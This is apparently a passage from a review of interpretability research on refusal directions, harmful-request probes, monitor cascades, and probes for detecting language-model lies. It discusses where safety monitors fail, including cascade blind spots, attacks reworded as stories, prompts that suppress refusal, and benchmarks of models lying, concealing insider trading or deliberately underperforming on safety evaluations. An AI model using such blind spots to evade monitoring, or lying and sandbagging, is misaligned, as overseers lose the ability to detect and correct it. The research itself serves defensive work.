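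Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether the directions act independently. Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the other component unchanged at that layer. But they found that removing either direction also weakened the other in later layers. So they proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They searched for directions that came close to this standard and found several in each model that still affected refusal, although each new one had less effect than the last.

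This test detects whether one component influences the other, not whether their effects on refusal interact. If a later layer adds half of x₁ to x₂, removing x₁ lowers x₂ and the pair fails the test, even though all the effects are additive. Conversely, if a model refuses only when x₁ and x₂ are both high, and neither component alters the other, the pair passes the test even though their effects on refusal interact strongly.

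Intervening on more of the independent directions at once had a larger effect on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, with diminishing returns after the fourth direction. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the improvements as additive and take them as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But a growing joint effect is additive only if it equals the sum of the separate effects. They also acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They have shown that refusal involves several directions that barely influence one another, but whether those directions interact is still open.

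### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

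The difference of means at the first token gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second token gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

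A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction promotes words with a refusing meaning, and that those words vary with context. If so, Arditi and colleagues' direction may represent a way of speaking more than a decision to decline.

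The experiment shows that the two features have different roles. They could still combine additively, for example if later layers add a fixed fraction of the harmfulness signal to the refusal signal. But the harmfulness direction interacts with the added question: it makes refusal words more likely after an ordinary request and less likely after the question. Because the effect changes sign, rescaling the outcome cannot remove the interaction. If the outcome is instead whether the model treats the request as harmful, the effect has the same sign in both cases.

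Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise reports that types of harm do not converge on one direction. We would expect this pattern if many separate harm detectors fed into one refusal mechanism.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activation between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3, an open model, to see which parts affected refusal. Within the model's representation of moral content, a single direction for harm accounted for nearly all the influence on refusal, but about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that representation. The model's moral judgments depended on moral content much more broadly. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusal seemed to depend on broad moral content, and the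 result for Qwen 2.5 was unclear.

### Backup features

The backup features that Prakash and colleagues found are still the clearest sign of true interaction. They become active only when other features are suppressed, so testing one feature at a time understates their role.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering may have another kind of backup for refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in these models than in ordinary chat models. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), the activations and the written reasoning carry parallel signals to refuse, and changing the activations only partly affects the reasoning. Measuring only the activations would therefore miss part of what sustains the refusal.

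### Dependence on the language of the prompt

If refusal were a single feature, its direction should work equally well in every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 14 languages and found roughly parallel refusal directions. The English direction changed refusal in all the other languages. But the models' activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which would weaken the signal to refuse even if its direction were the same.

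Only one of the 14, Yoruba, is clearly a language with little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. On a clustering score where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means overlap, harmful and harmless requests scored 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and less than 0.1 in the other three. The divergence may partly reflect the method. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the difference of means will capture little of refusal, regardless of which direction the model uses when it does refuse.

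Ivanova also added the English refusal direction to make the model safer, and measured how often it still complied with harmful requests.

| Language | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | −23 | −3.4 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | −47 | −2.4 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | −49 | −2.7 |

Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, where the most compliance remained. But the effect is largest in Tajik when measured in percentage points, and largest in Belarusian when measured in log-odds. The direction and the language appear to interact on both scales, but in opposite ways, and on some other scale the three effects would be equal. The figures show that adding the English direction does not make the model equally safe in every language, but they don't establish an interaction that holds regardless of scale.

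Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a different kind of dependence, between features associated with harmful or harmless responses and features that identify the language of the prompt. They located both kinds using feature dictionaries. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the two kinds had similar directions, especially in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest. In Gemma 2, they were largely separate. Changing the safety features could also change the language of the response, sometimes completely.

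They call this entanglement, but overlap between directions causes an additive side effect, not an interaction. If a safety direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for German, adding one unit of it always adds 0.3 units along the German direction, whatever else is in the activation. The partial cancellation between steering vectors for different traits is also additive. The results don't show whether the two kinds of feature also interact.

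### What a monitor on one direction would miss

The evidence is strongest for a shared output channel in the later layers that receives several distinct inputs. Models may also have independent routes to refusal and backup components, since one model can have all three. Each would cause a different problem for a monitor that watches one direction.

If many causes feed one output channel, a monitor on that channel should detect nearly all refusals, whatever their cause. It needs no interaction terms, even if the causes interact, because earlier layers have already combined them. But it will miss harmful requests that the model accepts. Zhao and colleagues found that some manipulative prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A detector based on harmfulness recognized 75% of the persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for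 a separate safety model.

If refusal has several independent directions, the monitor will detect only the refusals that involve the direction it measures. A simple fix is to measure the other directions too and add up their scores. Interaction terms would help only if the meaning of one score depended on another.

Backup parts are harder to monitor because the monitor may work perfectly in ordinary use. If further training or an unusual prompt later suppresses the watched feature, the monitor's score will fall even though a backup keeps the model refusing. A probe could also include the backup's direction, but it can't learn the right weight for that direction from ordinary training data because the backup is inactive in all of those examples.

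## Harmful requests: linear probes against probes with interaction terms

A monitor that tracks refusal misses the harmful requests that a model accepts, so developers also train probes to detect harm in the request itself. A linear probe can do this well only if harm lies roughly along one direction, or if earlier layers have already turned the relevant combinations of features into directions. Oldfield and colleagues measured how much this restriction hurts detection by adding interaction terms to linear probes and keeping everything else the same.

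### Adding products to a linear probe

They begin by averaging a model's activations at one layer over all the tokens in a prompt, which gives a single vector z. Their truncated polynomial classifier then computes a score:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The third adds products of pairs of entries, the fourth adds products of triples, and the experiments include products of up to five entries. The score is the log-odds that the prompt is harmful.

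Oldfield and colleagues train the probe one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze its weights, and fit the pairwise weights to correct its remaining errors. They then freeze those weights and move on to triples. One can therefore cut the formula off after any degree and still have a working probe. When they trained all the degrees at once, the shortened versions were unreliable. Geneticists also fit single effects first. This order makes sense for a monitor because the practical question is whether adding products improves on a fitted linear probe.

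The number of products is a problem. Activations in Gemma-3 27B have 5,376 entries, which form about 14 million distinct pairs and 26 billion distinct triples. Instead of learning a weight for each, Oldfield and colleagues take weighted sums of the entries and raise them to a power. Squaring z₁ + z₂, for example, gives z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², which includes the product of the two entries. Each degree uses 64 such sums:

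degree-k term = Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here uᵣ is a learned direction, uᵣ · z is the weighted sum that measures the activation along that direction, and λᵣ is the weight of the result. Each degree needs about 344,000 weights, and the full five-degree probe for Gemma has 1.38 million, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe. Results were similar with 32 to 256 directions per degree, but with only one direction, the extra terms often did not improve on the linear probe.

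The probe can also stop early on easy prompts. It computes the linear score, converts it to a probability of harm, and stops if the probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise, it adds the pairwise term and checks again, and so on up to the fifth degree. With τ = 0.1, a prompt that the linear probe puts at 0.03 is classified immediately, while one at 0.4 goes on to the pairwise term. With well-chosen thresholds, this cascade was about as accurate as the full polynomial and used only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. The computation saved is tiny compared with what Gemma uses, because even the full polynomial needs only about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while Gemma needs roughly 27 billion per token.

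### What the extra terms gain

The main test used WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labeled harmful or harmless, many of them worded to hide their purpose. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on four models, using whichever of two layers gave better results on prompts held out from training. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a small neural network with about as many weights as the polynomial.

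| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial probe | Gain | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 83.77 |
| Average | 85.88 | 86.74 | 0.87 | 86.40 |

Interaction terms raise accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and one point on this test set is 17 prompts. The neural network, which does not use explicit products, achieved more than half of that gain, so much of the benefit may come from using any more flexible probe.

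Oldfield and colleagues also tested a bilinear probe, whose formula contains only pairwise products. It averaged 86.39, half a point better than the linear probe. Someone who had started with the bilinear probe could have concluded that single entries add little once the products are included. Similarly, Huang and Mackay could explain most of the variance in an additive trait with an interaction term.

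The gains were larger on the prompts held out from the training set, averaging 1.3 points. All the probes scored about ten points higher on those prompts than on the test set, which suggests that the test prompts differ from the training prompts. In Qwen, the gain fell from 1.85 points on the held-out prompts to 0.04 on the test set. The products apparently captured some patterns specific to the training data.

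The paper's best result is an improvement of almost 10% in accuracy over a linear probe. It was found in Gemma at layer 40, for two categories of harm, private information about individuals and social stereotypes. Each category contains only a fraction of the 1,700 test prompts, and the largest of many such differences is probably partly due to chance.

Layer 40 was also a poor choice for the linear probe, which had an F1 of 86.9 there and 88.0 at layer 32. Moving to layer 32 raised the linear probe's F1 by 1.2 points, while adding all the products at layer 40 raised it by 1.6. The choice of layer mattered even more in Llama 3.2 3B. When Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers, both kinds of probe did best on the held-out prompts at layer 12, where the polynomial led by only 0.16 points on the test set. The same comparison in the larger Llama 3.1 8B gives a lead of 0.39 points.

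The polynomial looks better on unfamiliar data. Oldfield and colleagues took probes trained on WildGuardMix and applied them to ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the rest. The polynomial caught 82% and wrongly flagged 8.0%, and because it did better on both counts, the difference is not just a matter of where one sets the threshold. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 74.9%. (Both results are for Gemma at layer 40, where the linear probe was at a disadvantage.)

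### Products of entries and interactions between features

With the polynomial, unlike a neural network, one can calculate how much each pair of entries contributed to a classification. Oldfield and colleagues do this for a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The linear and pairwise terms together gave the request a score of 18.11, which clearly marks it as harmful, but the strongest pairs contributed only 0.005 each. They acknowledge that these combinations are dense and have no obvious meaning to a human.

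Even a large contribution from a pair of entries would not show that two meaningful features interact. Features are usually directions that involve many entries, so one feature can affect many products of entries. Suppose a feature of strength f sets two entries to the same value, z₁ = z₂ = f, and the log-odds of harm rise with the square of f. The probe can represent this curved effect with the product z₁z₂ = f², giving the pair a large weight although there is only one feature.

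Each term in the low-rank formula is a power of the activation's component along one direction, so the polynomial is a sum of nonlinear effects of single directions. It contains interactions between the activation's entries but none between its learned directions. Similarly, the product x₁x₂ is an interaction between x₁ and x₂, but it equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which has no interaction between x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

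The label can also create interactions, because "harmful" covers many categories, including privacy violations, stereotypes and weapons, and a prompt counts as harmful if it belongs to at least one of them.

Oldfield and colleagues suggest trying products of dictionary features, which would be easier to interpret because each feature may represent something meaningful. The result would still depend on the choice of dictionary.

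### An image and a text that are harmless apart

Some inputs are harmful only in combination. A picture of a pig and the caption "my coworker" are each harmless, but together they are an insult. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such cases, which they call implicit toxicity, in two models that accept images and text. LlavaGuard is a model built to judge whether images are safe, and Qwen3.5 is a general-purpose model.

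To isolate the combination, they ran each model on the image and text together, on the image alone and on the text alone. They then computed a residual from the three activations:

residual = (image and text) − (image only) − (text only) + baseline

This is the four-term formula for an interaction, applied to every entry of the activation. If the activation for the pair were the sum of an image part and a text part, both parts would cancel. Strictly, the baseline should be the activation when neither the image nor the text is present, but Park and colleagues used the average activation for benign image-text pairs. This choice shifts every residual by the same amount, so it makes no real difference to what a probe can learn from them. But a pair with no interaction would still have a nonzero residual, so the size of a residual does not measure the interaction.

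Park and colleagues trained one probe on the full activation for the image-text pair and another on the residual. Each probe classified inputs as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic. The table shows accuracy on a random sample of examples and on whole groups held out of training. The last column is a rate that measures how much the probe's classification depends on having both the image and the text.

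| Model and probe | Random sample | Held-out groups | Dependence on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, full activation | 91.3% | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard, residual | 98.3% | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5, full activation | 87.7% | 88.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5, residual | 63.0% | 64.2% | 21.0% |

In LlavaGuard, the accuracy of the probe on the full activation fell to about one in three on unfamiliar groups, which is chance level for three classes, while the accuracy of the probe on the residual did not drop. When Park and colleagues removed the image, the residual probe's average probability of implicit toxicity dropped from 0.86 to 0.02. Part of that drop is guaranteed by the method, since text alone has no combination to detect. Still, the results suggest that LlavaGuard represents the combination of image and text, and that a probe generalizes better once their separate contributions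 are removed.

The full-activation probe on Qwen3.5 seems to detect implicit toxicity well, but it assigned an average probability of 0.81 with the image and 0.82 without it, so it was relying on the text alone. Either Qwen3.5 barely represents the combination of image and text at that layer, or the wording of the dataset's toxic examples is enough to identify them. A monitor can therefore score well on a test designed around combinations without detecting combinations.

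The study doesn't show whether a linear probe would have been sufficient, because both of its probes were small neural networks. The activations came from layer 24, near the end of the model, so the model may already have represented the combination as a direction by that layer. Using the residual in a deployed monitor would also take a lot of compute, since it requires two extra runs of the model for every input.

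Features with large residuals were not necessarily useful for control either. Park and colleagues ranked dictionary features by average residual size. In LlavaGuard, deleting the top feature had no measurable effect on a classifier that takes the dictionary features as input, while deleting a lower-ranked one reduced the classifier's implicit-toxicity signal from 87% to zero without disturbing benign examples. Removing selected feature directions during generation had a much smaller effect on LlavaGuard's responses. Across 200 test cases, the share with unsafe responses fell from 95.5% to 92% according to one judge model, and from 91% to 83.5% according to another. In Qwen3.5, they found no feature whose deletion suppressed the signal without disturbing benign examples.

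### Long inputs

Companies that deploy probes also need them to work on inputs far longer than the training examples. The main difficulty with long inputs is how to combine the scores of different tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which a harmful request might sit among several repositories of ordinary code.

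A linear probe that averages over tokens fails to detect a short harmful request in a very long input. If the request has 100 tokens that each score +10, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σ aⱼ(v · yⱼ), where aⱼ is proportional to exp(q · yⱼ)

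Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and q and v are learned directions. The component along q determines how much a token counts, and the component along v determines whether it counts toward harm or against it. The formula multiplies a function of the first component by the second, so an attention probe has a kind of interaction built in. But attention only reduces the dilution. For the 100 harmful tokens to make up half of the weighted average, each would need about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token.

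Kramár and colleagues found that computing attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and taking the highest works better. The table compares this design with others. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Overall error |
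|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The second row shows that a linear probe can find a short attack in a long input if it uses the highest running average instead of the overall average. However, this causes many false alarms, because the highest of several hundred thousand scores is likely to be a mistake. The probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The windowed design performed nearly as well when trained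 only on short prompts.

These figures overstate the gain from using nonlinear probes instead of linear ones. Kramár and colleagues report that they had tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a range of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94 and the best nonlinear designs reached 0.975. The advantage of nonlinearity on those datasets is therefore about three points rather than sixteen. The attention probes also differ from the linear ones in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between features.

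Anthropic had much more success with a linear probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 attempts by human attackers, it did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a smaller classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe.

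The probe differs from Google DeepMind's linear baseline in three ways that probably matter. It uses the activations of every layer, and performance fell when it used fewer layers. This may be because different layers turn different combinations into directions, or because the additional layers average out noise. The probe also smooths its score over neighboring tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. Finally, training gives the most weight to tokens that already have high scores, which keeps the probe from learning that the harmless opening of a harmful exchange is harmful. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and using both worked best.

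The two companies' results are hard to compare directly. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they did not test inputs as long as Google DeepMind's. Requests about cyberattacks may also be harder to classify, because those from attackers and defenders look similar.

A third design keeps a running summary of the conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Reflection AI that updates a small internal state at every token, so the same words can get different scores after different conversations. The paper divides conversations into chunks that each contain one request, action or explanation, and labels each chunk separately. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Both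 had thresholds that flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. The probe has about 350,000 weights, and running it on an additional GPU reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6%.

### Cascades of cheap and costly monitors

All these probes need very little computation compared with a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a monitor model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A polynomial probe would still need thousands of times less computation than such a monitor, so computation is a weak reason to avoid interaction terms.

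Probes cost much less to run than language models, so it is attractive to run a probe on every input and a language model only on doubtful ones. Kramár and colleagues build such a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes inputs below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Some cascades outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

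Anthropic's cascade has a single threshold. When an exchange exceeds it, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The sum works better than either monitor alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. The company's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

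A cascade is itself an interaction, since the second monitor's score affects the outcome only if the first monitor's score is in the right range. If the first probe confidently scores an attack as harmless, the attack never reaches the stronger monitor. Similarly, the product terms in the polynomial cascade can correct the linear probe only where its score is uncertain. Both the polynomial cascade and Anthropic's would therefore miss a harmful combination of features that a linear probe confidently scores as harmless. Google DeepMind's cascade might still catch it, because its first stage is a nonlinear probe. Developers can reduce these misses by lowering the threshold for escalation, and Anthropic's probe escalates about a hundred exchanges for every one that the system finally flags.

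The blind spot is more serious if attackers can find it easily. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks as parts of a story, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's system over an estimated 1,700 hours, and found only one way to get detailed answers to most of the test questions. One likely reason for the difference is that the Gemini probes score only the input, whereas Anthropic's probe keeps scoring the exchange as the model responds, so it can still flag a disguised request once the answer begins to appear.

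## Deception: why probes fail on new kinds of lie

Readers can usually recognize a harmful request from its text, but they cannot always recognize a lie that way. For example, whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. A probe might detect such a lie, because activations may record what the model knows as well as what it is about to write. Yet probes that detect one kind of lie almost perfectly often do no better than guessing on another.

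### Belief and assertion

Researchers who build lie detectors mostly leave intent out of their definition of lying. In *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), a model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false. *The Geometry of Lies*, by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), explains that a model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. Under this definition, a model that is mistaken is not lying, and neither is one that misleads people with true statements.

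Beliefs are hard to verify, so the labels in these datasets are uncertain. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave deceptively. For most families, it found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some models may have learned to give a false reply automatically. Cooney and colleagues also had a language model check the answer key for one part of Liars' Bench, where models answer questions about hazardous science. That model disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers.

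A model lies when it asserts a claim it doesn't believe or denies one it does. It is honest when it asserts a claim it believes or denies one it doesn't. Lying therefore follows the "exactly one present" rule, where the two conditions are believing a claim and asserting it. No weighted sum of belief and assertion can separate lies from honest answers, so a linear probe will succeed only if the model has already combined the two into a direction, as OthelloGPT did with disc color and turn, or if some other feature distinguishes the lies.

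### Early success and a harder benchmark

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known early success with deception probes. They trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether it had been told to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They paired these instructions with simple factual statements and left out the end of each statement, so the probe could not rely on whether it was true. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

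Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole responses. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in role-playing scenarios. The AUROCs do not depend on a threshold, so the correction leaves them unchanged.

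The method works better in some models than in others. Natarajan and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with the same instructions had an AUROC of only 0.518 for detecting deliberate underperformance and averaged 0.689 over ten test sets.

Liars' Bench gives stronger evidence of these failures. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models, divided into seven datasets. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions perform close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The hardest dataset is the Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

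### Adding interaction terms

If lying depends on a combination of features, a probe with products of activation entries might succeed where a linear one fails. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this using the pairwise version of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe. They trained it on standard honest and deceptive examples, plus 1,000 from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested it on four of the Liars' Bench datasets:

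- **Convincing Game:** the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender Secret:** a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies it.
- **Harm-Pressure Choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly.
- **Knowledge Report:** the model denies knowing such an answer.

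The table gives each probe's AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers one fifth and two thirds of the way through the model.

| Test set | Linear, early / late layer | Pairwise, early / late layer | Trained on the test set's own data, early / late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
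| Knowledge Report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Interaction terms made detection slightly worse on average, but in Gemma-2-27B they raised the average AUROC slightly, from 0.49 to 0.54. Almost all of that gain came from the Knowledge Report, where the AUROC on ordinary activations rose from below chance (0.35) to roughly chance (0.54). Moustafa and colleagues did not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

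The probes in the last column had a different input from the linear and pairwise probes, so we can't treat their scores as what a perfect general probe would reach. The linear and pairwise probes read the original answer. For the last column, the researchers followed each answer with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the reply "No", and the probes read the activation at the end of that exchange.

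A fairer comparison is with another linear probe in the study, which also read the follow-up exchange but was trained on the general training data. Its average AUROC was 0.41, so with the same type of probe and the same input, changing the training data raised the average to 0.93. Natarajan and colleagues, who didn't use a follow-up question, also found that linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset did well, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. A linear probe is evidently flexible enough to separate lies from honest answers within most datasets, although it may do so by detecting something other than lying.

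The poor results for the pairwise probe are weak evidence against interactions. A probe can learn that a feature means one thing in context A and another in context B only if its training data include both. If all the lies in the training data come from A, multiplying the feature by the context adds no information beyond the feature itself, and the data don't determine how the probe should weight the feature in B.

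### What an AUROC of 0.13 means

A probe with an AUROC of 0.13 scores a random lie above a random honest answer only 13% of the time. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.87, so the direction carries a signal. But nobody would know to reverse it without labeled lies of the new kind, and reversing it would lower the late-layer result for the Convincing Game from 0.84 to 0.16.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the probe scores denials as more honest than other answers, whether or not they are lies. In Llama's version of the Knowledge Report, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe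 that only scored denials as more honest than other answers would therefore have an AUROC of 0.084, and would look like a strongly reversed lie detector even though it contained no information about lying.

Extreme AUROCs are also easy to get by chance on this dataset. At Llama's middle layer, the central 95% of AUROCs from random directions reaches 0.926. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so the range must also extend down to about 0.07. The activations probably differ so much between denials and other answers that a random direction often separates them.

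Probes fail on new kinds of lie for at least three possible reasons. Deception may be several different things, each with its own direction. The probe may have learned something that merely correlated with lying in its training data. Or a direction's meaning may depend on the context, which would be an interaction.

### Several kinds of lie

The best support for the idea that deception is several different things comes from a study of 2,000 probes. Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions to be honest or deceptive, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%.

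They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe for each. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, improved the average AUROC by 0.032 over the original instructions. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set improved it by 0.108, to 0.797. In a test where a role put the model under pressure to misstate facts it knew, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

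The figure of 0.108 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the test set. The best of 16 noisy scores will be higher than average even if all the probes are equally good. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset, it came first again on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. On newly generated examples of each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three types expected by chance.

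Even with this advantage, matching the probe to the lie closed only about a third of the gap between the original probe and probes trained on the test datasets. There is also less variety than the 16 names suggest, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85.

Using a different weighted sum for each kind of lie is an interaction in the statistical sense, because a feature's weight depends on the kind of lie. Similarly, an additive model fitted the yeast strains with foreign galactose genes well only when it used separate weights for them. But one weighted sum can still cover several kinds of lie if each kind's direction is inactive during the others, because one can then add the detectors together.

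*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single sum is enough to detect different kinds of lie. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to one another. They did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed on a dataset in which the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies because they went against that instruction. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, where chance is 0.5.

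Yet one linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that context always reverses a direction's meaning. Under the inverted dataset's "exactly one" rule, a statement counts as a lie if it is false or if the instruction asks for dishonesty, but not both. Since the probe worked on this dataset too, some direction in the activations must separate lies from honest statements there, whether or not it represents dishonesty in general.

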